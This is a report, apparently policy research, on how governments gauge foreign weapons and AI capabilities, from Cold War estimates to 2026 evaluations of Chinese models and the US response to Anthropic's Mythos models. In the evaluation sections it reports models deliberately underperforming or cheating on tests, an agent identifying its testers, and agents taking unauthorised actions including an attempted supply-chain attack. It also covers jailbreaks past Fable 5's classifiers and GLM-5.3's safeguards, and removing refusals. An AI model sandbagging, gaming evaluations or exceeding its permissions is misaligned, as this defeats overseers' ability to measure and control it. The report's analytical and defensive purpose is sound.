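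Hillenkoetter told Congress that he didn't think the agencies had been taken by surprise, since their estimate was off by only "a few months". That was true only if measured from the date they had called remotely possible. The Air Force then made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet capability. In October 1949 it judged that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States, but even at the end of 1951 the Soviet Union had only a handful of weapons it could deliver.

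### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then greatly expanded its work on them. From the mid-1970s it built up Biopreparat, a huge research organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 scientific institutes and production sites under civilian cover and five military ones.

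Western governments had grounds for suspicion in 1979, when anthrax killed people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. US analysts suspected an accident at the facility, but much of their evidence was second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review the evidence. According to the National Security Archive, he doubted the analysts' explanation because he doubted their sources. The analysts were right that anthrax had escaped from the facility.

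Even so, an accident at one site could not show how large the whole programme was. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989 and a second senior scientist followed in 1992. By then the Soviet Union, and after it Russia, had been violating the treaty for nearly two decades. Analysts may have known more than the public record suggests. An unknown number of CIA reports are still secret, and the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas could not see them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

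Leitenberg and Zilinskas also call a US deception campaign in the late 1960s "a horrendous mistake". The campaign falsely implied that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. It may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never given up such weapons, and so given the Soviet programme a justification.

### India, 1974 to 1998

US agencies followed India's nuclear work from the 1950s but gave no warning of its first test, in May 1974. In 1972 they had put the chance of a test within several years at roughly even. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* describes the official post-mortem, which found that reporting on the subject had fallen off in the 20 months before the test and that officials had "no sense of urgency" about it. Analysts in Washington, London and Bonn had also assumed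 that India would not make a bomb with material from foreign reactors, which it had promised to use peacefully, but India used plutonium from a Canadian reactor.

The agencies did much better in 1995, when they noticed preparations at Pokhran, India's desert test site, in satellite pictures that one analyst called "clear as mud". The US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed a photograph of the site to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned him that a test would backfire. President Bill Clinton then phoned the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, and India did not test.

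It is less clear that the warning prevented anything. Burr (2013) thinks Rao had authorised the preparations without intending to carry out the test. In January 1996 the State Department's intelligence bureau judged that it would be typical of Rao to let the scientists prepare a test and never approve it. The bureau had accurately read a foreign leader's intentions, which agencies usually find hard to do.

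The protest also gave India an idea of what American satellites could see, and India hid its work at Pokhran much better before the next tests. But the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which took office in March 1998, had openly promised voters that it would "induct" nuclear weapons. Its leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had asked Wisner in 1996, "What if we start underground tests?", and the US embassy had concluded that he favoured testing. Yet a declassified CIA paper of 13 April 1998 suggested that India's nuclear policy was not about to change (Richelson 2006, *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*). India tested four weeks later, on 11 May.

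An inquiry led by Admiral David Jeremiah into the American failure to foresee India's 1998 nuclear tests found that officials had expected the BJP, like a Western party, to drop its promises once in power. Indian officials had also assured the Americans that they would do nothing hasty. The intelligence agencies collected more satellite images than their staff could study, and did not examine some that could have given early warning until it was too late. Best (1998) argues in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* that analysts' assumptions would be harder to fix than the agencies' organisation, because analysts tend to dismiss any step that looks irrational to them. Jeremiah doubted that a warning would have stopped the tests.

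### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies told the president and Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. They expected Iraq to have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody intervened. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The American-led team that then searched the country found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

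Some of the evidence was poor. CIA analysts thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, while experts at the US Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. Claims about mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on one Iraqi defector in Germany, who had made them up.

The agencies also had reasons to suspect the worst. Iraq had previously deceived international inspectors, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered weapons work that the agencies had missed. Bollfrass thinks Iraq's deliberate vagueness about its weapons, which was meant to deter Iran, most likely affected the estimates too. Given this history, analysts could take a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no revived nuclear programme, but the agencies kept their main conclusions despite the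 inspectors' reports.

Bollfrass regards Iraq as a major exception to the usual pattern of underestimates. Even if overestimates are rare, this one helped to justify a war, so counting it as one mistake among hundreds understates its importance. A government considering force against a rival's AI project would want to know how often its agencies' warnings are right. It would learn little from a high score that came mostly from correctly expecting nothing to happen.

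### The DeepSeek surprise, 2025

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model in January 2025. The company said that R1 beat o1, a leading OpenAI model, on several benchmarks, and that its models had cost far less to develop. Within days, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading American AI developers.

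An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, argues that the signs about DeepSeek had been public since 2023, the year the company was founded. Chinese media had written about its plan to build AGI and its "massive" new office, and the American research firm SemiAnalysis had published several pieces on what the company could do. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, where the city government offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) toward computing costs. An analyst who followed Chinese AI policy would have had reason to watch companies there.

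On this account, the agencies needed attention and expertise more than secrets. The article criticizes them for still devoting most of their resources to traditional threats. It also describes how an analyst must clear bureaucratic hurdles before talking to an American technology company, because the agencies treat the conversation as "foreign intelligence collection".

These signs look stronger in hindsight than they would have in 2023. The "massive" office measured 1,950 square metres, about a quarter of a football pitch. Hangzhou's subsidies were open to other developers too, and many Chinese start-ups got flattering press. An analyst who put the clues together could have added DeepSeek to a list of companies to watch, but could not have known from them that it was about to release a model close to the best American ones.

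Opinions differ on how surprising DeepSeek's achievement was. Some Pentagon employees had used the company's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024, and it released a preview of R1 that November. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend of falling prices. Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down the achievement, but the trend was real.

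Nobody outside the government knows what the agencies had told officials in secret. The Cipher Brief infers from the officials' surprise that they had received no proper warning. But they may have received one and ignored it, in which case better spying would not have helped.

### How far the record applies to AI

The success of 1949 will be hard to repeat with AI. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters particles that another country can collect thousands of kilometres away without the testing country's help. A company can test inside its own data centre whether its model can break into computer networks, and the test leaves no physical trace that another country could collect from abroad. The nearest equivalent to those particles is a public release, which the company can postpone or skip.

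Nuclear analysts could also look for plutonium and enriched uranium. A bomb requires one or the other, and both take large industrial plants to produce. Chips are a weaker clue to what an AI company can do. Bollfrass found that stricter international inspections of civilian nuclear sites tended to improve intelligence assessments, even when inspectors saw only the declared sites. AI companies undergo no comparable inspections.

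In these respects the Soviet biological programme is a closer parallel. Its scientists worked in buildings that could pass for ordinary laboratories, and foreign governments learned its true size from people who had worked there. Unlike Biopreparat, AI companies need to attract customers. They advertise their models, publish papers and compete for staff, and many openly say that they want to build AGI. So an analyst rarely has to guess whether a company is trying, which was the hardest question about India. It is harder to guess what the company's government will do with the result, which the government itself may not yet know.

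Mistakes about timing matter more with AI. In 1949 the United States learned of the Soviet bomb after the test, but it still had more than two years before the Soviets had even a handful of usable weapons. A company that has trained a dangerous model can copy it within hours, although running many copies at once takes a lot of chips. Hillenkoetter could defend an error of a few months as small, but if Chinese models trail American ones by seven or eight months, as Rosen and Covino estimated, the same error could use up much of a government's lead time.

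Faster change might also help agencies learn. Most of the assessments Miller studied looked up to ten years ahead, so analysts could wait a long time to learn whether they were right. An agency that wrote down forecasts for each Chinese lab over the next six months, with probabilities, could check them several times a year against the models those labs release.

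## Can a government tell how dangerous a foreign AI model is?

When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, any government can download them and test the model on its own machines, without espionage or the company's permission. If the company only sells access, a government can still send the model questions, as a customer would. A government can't do either if the company keeps the model internal. Every Chinese model on which CAISI has published results was open-weight or about to become so. That is lucky for the US government, but future models may not be open-weight.

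### How a test works

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, including harmful tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a typical one. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June 2026. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the setup was correct. It then gave the model tasks in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics.

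One of the hacking tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It can use tools and read the results, for up to 300 messages per flaw. There are 16 markers of success, and the hardest is making V8 run any code the attacker likes. The score is the share of all the markers the model reaches.

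CAISI gave American models the same tasks, because a score means little without something to compare it with. It used versions with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, since a refusal would hide what the model could do. It then combined the results using item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results, assuming that

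chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. In the spring of 2026, CAISI rated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

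A single score for overall ability can hide the fact that a model is dangerous in one area. A model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else would get a middling overall score, so CAISI also calculates a separate score for hacking.

### Why a weak attempt understates ability

In October 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly reported that a dangerous model was harmless. It was testing GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August to replace GLM-5.2. On the first run GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The testers found this odd, read the logs, and saw that the model had never submitted an attack for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. The software that connected the model to the test had also lost most of the record of the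 model's earlier reasoning.

The institute changed three settings, mainly so that the model could see its own earlier reasoning, and ran the test again. GLM-5.3 now scored 8.34. The table compares results from several testers, converted to percentages:

| Model | Japan, first setup | Japan, corrected setup | CAISI | Z.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21.4 | none published |
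| GLM-5.3 | 3.8 | 52.1 | about 61 (best of three tries) | about 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 32.6 | not rerun | 38.1 | – |

The correction barely affected GLM-5.2 but raised GLM-5.3's score almost fourteenfold. Testers therefore can't assume that a setup that worked for one model will work for the next, even one from the same company. The institute could not tell which of the three changes had mattered most. On the model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai advises anyone reproducing its scores to leave the reasoning effort at maximum.

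Test results also depend on how many tries the model gets. The Japanese testers gave the model one try at each task, while CAISI gave it three and kept the best. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, and an 88% chance in twenty. Attackers can try as many times as their budget allows, at least until a defender notices. Testers also limit how much computing a model can use on a task, and Britain's AISI found that raising the limit changes both the model's measured ability and how fast AI seems to be progressing.

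A test can show that a model is able to do something under the test's conditions, but a low score may only mean that nobody has yet found out how to make the model do it. The Japanese institute wrote that failing to find an ability in an open-weight model does not show that the ability is absent, because attackers can change the model's tools, the information it has and how many times it tries.

A model could also deliberately do badly in tests. In one experiment, AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment, and the agent worked out AISI's name and identified one of its human operators. If a model could recognise a foreign tester this way, the company that made it could, in principle, train it to fail the dangerous tasks. AISI has tried ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform.

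Scores can also be too high. AISI found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking instructions in some of its tests. The flaws ExploitBench uses are public, so a model may have been trained on descriptions of them, and a high score does not show that it can find new ones. The test also uses V8 on its own, whereas an attacker would have to get past a real browser's further protections.

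### What CAISI has found in Chinese models

CAISI first evaluated a Chinese developer, DeepSeek, in 2025. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". His department both promotes American AI and tests its competitors, so an outsider might wonder whether CAISI chose tests that would favor American models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI addressed this concern by committing to its tests before it had the results.

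In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was behind even older American models such as GPT-5 on hacking and software tasks. The Chinese models of 2026 were much stronger. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It still scored far below Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, with 21.4% against 57.2% on ExploitBench and 39.3% against 65.6% on a set of hacking puzzles.

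Later that month the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, it scored 32% on ExploitBench but never got V8 to run code of its choice, which the best models managed on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers also had it attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. The simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had got it inside.

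CAISI published its newest result, an assessment of GLM-5.3, on 17 September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 a score of about 61% on ExploitBench, higher than the 57.2% it gave Mythos Preview in July. But keeping the best of three tries raises a score by an unknown amount, so the two scores don't show which model is better.

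### Did a Chinese open-weight model equal Mythos?

GLM-5.2 did not match Mythos on CAISI's figures. Whether GLM-5.3 does depends on the task and on which Mythos model is meant. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* gives Z.ai's own results, which put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of the later Mythos 5 at finding flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% on the same test. With three leading models within a point of one another, the test has probably become too easy to separate them. Mythos 5 was far ahead at turning flaws into working attacks, with 78.0% against GLM-5.3's 54.4%.

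Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that GLM-5.3 and the earlier Mythos Preview are both strong at building complete attacks without human help. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's Chinese developer, Z.ai, so it had reason to draw attention to the model's dangers. The Japanese institute has no such stake, and it saw GLM-5.3 produce attacks that ran code of the model's choice for 7 of the 41 flaws.

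GLM-5.3 had more trouble with longer attacks. Irregular gave it thirteen attack scenarios with several stages each, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. It is therefore roughly fair to say that GLM-5.3 "equalled Mythos" at building single attacks, if that means the April version of Mythos, but wrong to say that it equalled Mythos 5 in general.

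GLM-5.3 could be more useful to criminals than a stronger American model because its safeguards are weaker. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. None of these techniques worked on the protected Claude models they tested. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an attack when the request did not sound malicious. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

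### Biology, and the timing of results

We can learn much less about biological weapons from the published tests. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and recorded how often it answered and in how much detail. It answered more often than American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows how readily the model helps but not how useful its help would be. Measuring usefulness would take experiments in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it. The difference in performance between the groups is the model's "uplift", and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating it.

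Results also have to arrive early enough to be useful. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. CAISI published its assessment 34 days later, and Japan's institute published one after 77 days. On 2 October, seven weeks after the release, the Japanese institute still reported that advanced attack skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, because it had tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2.

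The Kimi K3 test was much faster. The two institutes published a preliminary result a week after the release and four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai created a short delay for GLM-5.3 by first giving access only to selected security partners. Such delays are valuable to a foreign government because attackers have the model once the weights are out. A warning after that can still help defenders decide what to repair first.

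### How far behind are Chinese models?

Officials often want a single number for the gap between Chinese and American models. The usual method is to find the American model that performs about as well as the new Chinese one, and count the months between their releases. The answers vary a lot, even for the same Chinese model:

| Who measured, in 2026 | Chinese model | What they compared | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
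| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | tests that DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | nine tests in five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | all-round ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short hacking tasks | about 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |

The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by six months because of the choice of tests. CAISI found the model 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a public test of software repair, but 34 points behind on CAISI's own private software test. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on public tests or similar material. The private test may also be harder. A government that relied on the developer's figures would have thought China much closer to the United States than CAISI did.

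This helps explain how two Washington think tanks could give such different estimates. Rosen and Covino at IAPS gave seven to eight months for Chinese models in general, which is close to CAISI's all-round figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The America First Policy Institute gave three months for open-weight models. They could both be right, since the estimates cover different groups of models. A reader who needs to know when Chinese hackers will have a certain ability should check which skill and which tests each estimate is based on before choosing between them.

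Open-weight models seem to have narrowed the gap with frontier models in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would catch up as fast with the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview. If Fasano and colleagues are right that the two are similar at building attacks, the jump took no longer to match than earlier, smaller advances. One model's result on one skill is weak grounds for expecting the next jump to be matched in four months too.

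Release dates are also an imperfect measure of when a company gained an ability. Suppose Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for two months before announcing it, and Z.ai had been using GLM-5.3 for one month before releasing it. Z.ai would then have gained the ability five months after Anthropic, rather than the four months between the announcement and the release. Both periods of internal use are invented, and outsiders rarely know the real ones. A government's lead time also doesn't have to start or end on a release date.

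### Private models and private tools

In June 2026 the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 claimed that its Tulongfeng system matched Mythos when paired with the company's other tools. Downloading an open-weight model would not be enough to check this claim, because the result also depends on those tools. A security company can give a model the company's own records of past flaws, programs that search code automatically, and experts who decide which leads to follow. CAISI gives every model the same simple set of tools. This makes comparisons between models fair, but evaluators learn little about what a specialist company could do with one of them.

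The claim is plausible because specialised systems have helped weaker models beat stronger ones before. But it is also good advertising for a company that sells security products.

Outsiders could still establish some of the truth. Qihoo could hand over a list of new flaws that Tulongfeng had found, and the developers of the affected software could confirm they were real. This would show that Qihoo had found the flaws, but its human researchers might have done most of the work. In a better test, a neutral body would hide new flaws in software and give Tulongfeng and Mythos the same time to find and exploit them while observers watched. Both companies would have to agree. To learn how much the model contributed, the testers would also have to run Qihoo's tools with a weaker model.

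A government expecting an attack from Qihoo would care mostly about what the whole system can do. It would care how much of that ability comes from the model if it wanted to know how far the ability might spread, because other groups could copy a set of weights much more easily than years of private records and a staff of experts.

Without cooperation, the government has to rely on the intelligence methods it would use for any secret project. The same goes for a model that a Chinese lab has trained but not released. The remit of CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, now includes assessing adversaries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the centre can't test a model until it has access to it.

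### Building the worst case

Philip Zelikow, a historian who directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, and his colleagues have proposed that governments study the most dangerous AI that adversaries could build, as well as the products companies sell. A test of a commercial product measures what it does roughly as sold, but an enemy might remove its safeguards, train it further on secret material, and connect it to specialised tools.

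To apply the proposal to hacking, a government laboratory might take the best open-weight model available, remove its refusals, train it on flaws that the state's own hackers have collected, and give it their best tools. It would then measure what the improved model can do. If that model can break into a power company's network when the original couldn't, the government has learned something that no test of the original would have shown. The government could also have used this method to estimate whether Qihoo's claim was realistic without access to Tulongfeng. Ordinary tests tend to give a minimum for what a rival can do. This kind of study would move the estimate closer to a maximum but wouldn't reach it, because a rival might think of something that the laboratory hadn't.

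The obvious objection is that the laboratory would create the danger it was meant to study. Someone could steal the improved model, or the government might decide it was too useful to destroy. A rival that heard of the work might take it for a weapons programme and speed up its own, much as American deception in the 1960s may have encouraged the Soviet biological weapons programme.

In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's systems depend on. It has since tightened the security of its tests and says there is more to do. A laboratory that deliberately made its models more dangerous would need much stronger containment than AISI had.

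The objection is more serious when a study could give adversaries something they don't already have. When a capable hacking model is free to download, criminals and foreign states can improve it whatever the government does, so a careful official study adds fairly little to the danger and could help defenders find what to repair. In biology, a laboratory might produce a design or method that nobody else had, and a leak could cause harm that can't be fixed with a software patch.

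A government can also learn about the worst case without building all of it. AISI has tested whether leading coding agents could recreate published biological AI tools from limited information, which helps show whether restricting access to those tools would keep them from an adversary. A laboratory could also use harmless substitutes to measure how well a model does each step of a dangerous task. The estimate would be less certain, because success at the separate steps doesn't prove that anyone could combine them, but there would be no finished weapon to steal.

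## How did governments respond to the Mythos models in 2026?

The closest thing to a real test of the response chain came in 2026, when Anthropic built models that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The US government was dealing with a domestic company. Anthropic was based in San Francisco, sent engineers to Washington for meetings, and obeyed a Commerce Department order the evening it arrived. The British government and the EU could ask Anthropic for access to the models, but they couldn't stop the US government from taking it away. The American record therefore shows roughly the best a government can hope for. Other governments were closer to the position the US would be in if a Chinese company built such models first.

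### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The US government was trying to remove Anthropic from its military systems before it learned of Mythos. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) traces the dispute to a $200 million contract Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, but Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, but Anthropic refused two days later.

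On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Anthropic's Claude models in the Pentagon's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic received the notice the next day, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Hegseth had also announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon, but the formal letter was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interpreted the designation as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

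One law the Pentagon invoked defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" national security systems. Senator Mark Kelly read this definition to a senior Pentagon official at a hearing, according to a transcript from his office. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term, which is hard to describe as sabotage. The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view of the risk.

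The designation damaged relations between the government and Anthropic just before the two had to deal with a dangerous capability together. It was unrelated to what an enemy could do with Anthropic's models.

### The April warning

Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and security researchers early access so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. The programme later grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that major companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure.

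The US government got its first warning without any spying, because the developer announced the capability and private companies confirmed it. Officials took the warning seriously but disagreed about what to do. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, who is usually sceptical of such dangers, conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side". Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, proposed that developers prove their models safe before release, as drug companies do. The White House also reportedly stalled a plan to give more companies access to Mythos, partly because there wasn't enough computing power.

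Meanwhile, other officials wanted to use the model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks in mid-April between the White House and Anthropic about deploying it across the federal government. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. That argument is hard to reconcile with the NSA's use of the model, but the NSA had good reason to find out what Mythos could do to American networks.

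On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government before release.

### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave the most alarming account of the NSA's work. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

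Rudd was not at the hearing to confirm it. The Senate Banking Committee's official hearing page, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from an industry association, two think tanks and a research institute. Warner was also arguing for mandatory testing before release, so a dramatic example suited his case.

Other accounts were more modest. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run the tests together. In the version carried by KIRO 7, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, the official said Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, quoted Warner in an article and later regretted leaving out the caveats. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked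 by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes his view that the result "surely depends" on combining Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". Joshi also wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The NSA declined to comment.

The official's version is more credible than Warner's because it separates finding a flaw from breaking in. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to build a working attack, reach the system and escape notice. The agency's own testers may also have started with access that a foreign hacker would first have to gain. Even the official's version is worrying, because if Mythos could find flaws within hours in some of the government's most carefully protected systems, ordinary company networks probably have many more. Outsiders cannot tell from either account how many systems the tests covered or how serious the flaws were.

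### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, two days before Warner spoke, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few trusted Glasswing partners, and released Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public.

The argument that followed was about how those safeguards work. Anthropic runs smaller AI systems called classifiers alongside Fable 5 to block the model when a user seems to want help with hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, the company set them to block many requests that are probably harmless as well. A jailbreak, which is a way past the classifiers, may therefore unlock only something harmless that they would have blocked out of caution. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, would be far more serious. Anthropic wrote that it, the US government, Britain's AISI and several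 private groups had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

Researchers at Amazon then found a prompt that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

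Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers' automated tasks stopped partway through, and some customers rushed to replace Fable 5 with other models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

Officials gave more than one reason for the order. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick's letter pointed to possible use by military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Officials also told Anthropic that they knew of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The two reasons are compatible, since a jailbreak would be more dangerous if a foreign intelligence service used it, but neither explains the whole order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence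 users from certain countries, yet he restricted people of every foreign nationality. The jailbreak doesn't explain the restrictions on Mythos 5, because the safeguards Amazon had got past were on Fable 5, and Mythos 5 went only to partners Anthropic had already vetted.

### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic disputed the order the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, leading developers could hardly release anything.

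Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the episode ended, reports that three less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5: Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Chinese intelligence could therefore have got these particular results from a Chinese model.

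Anthropic ran these tests itself and was losing business every day the order lasted. It first mentioned only minor flaws that were already known, then added in a second account that Fable 5 had written code to exploit one. The comparison shows that Amazon's researchers had obtained nothing unusual from Fable 5, but someone else might have got more out of the same technique. The officials who read the report on 12 June had no way to know what else the technique could produce. They could have asked CAISI to run the same prompts on a few other models, which might have taken a day or two.

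By 14 June, more than 80 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, and the number later passed 100. They wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". This supports Anthropic's case against the order, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's own claim that Mythos 5 does this work more effectively than any other model.

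### How the models came back

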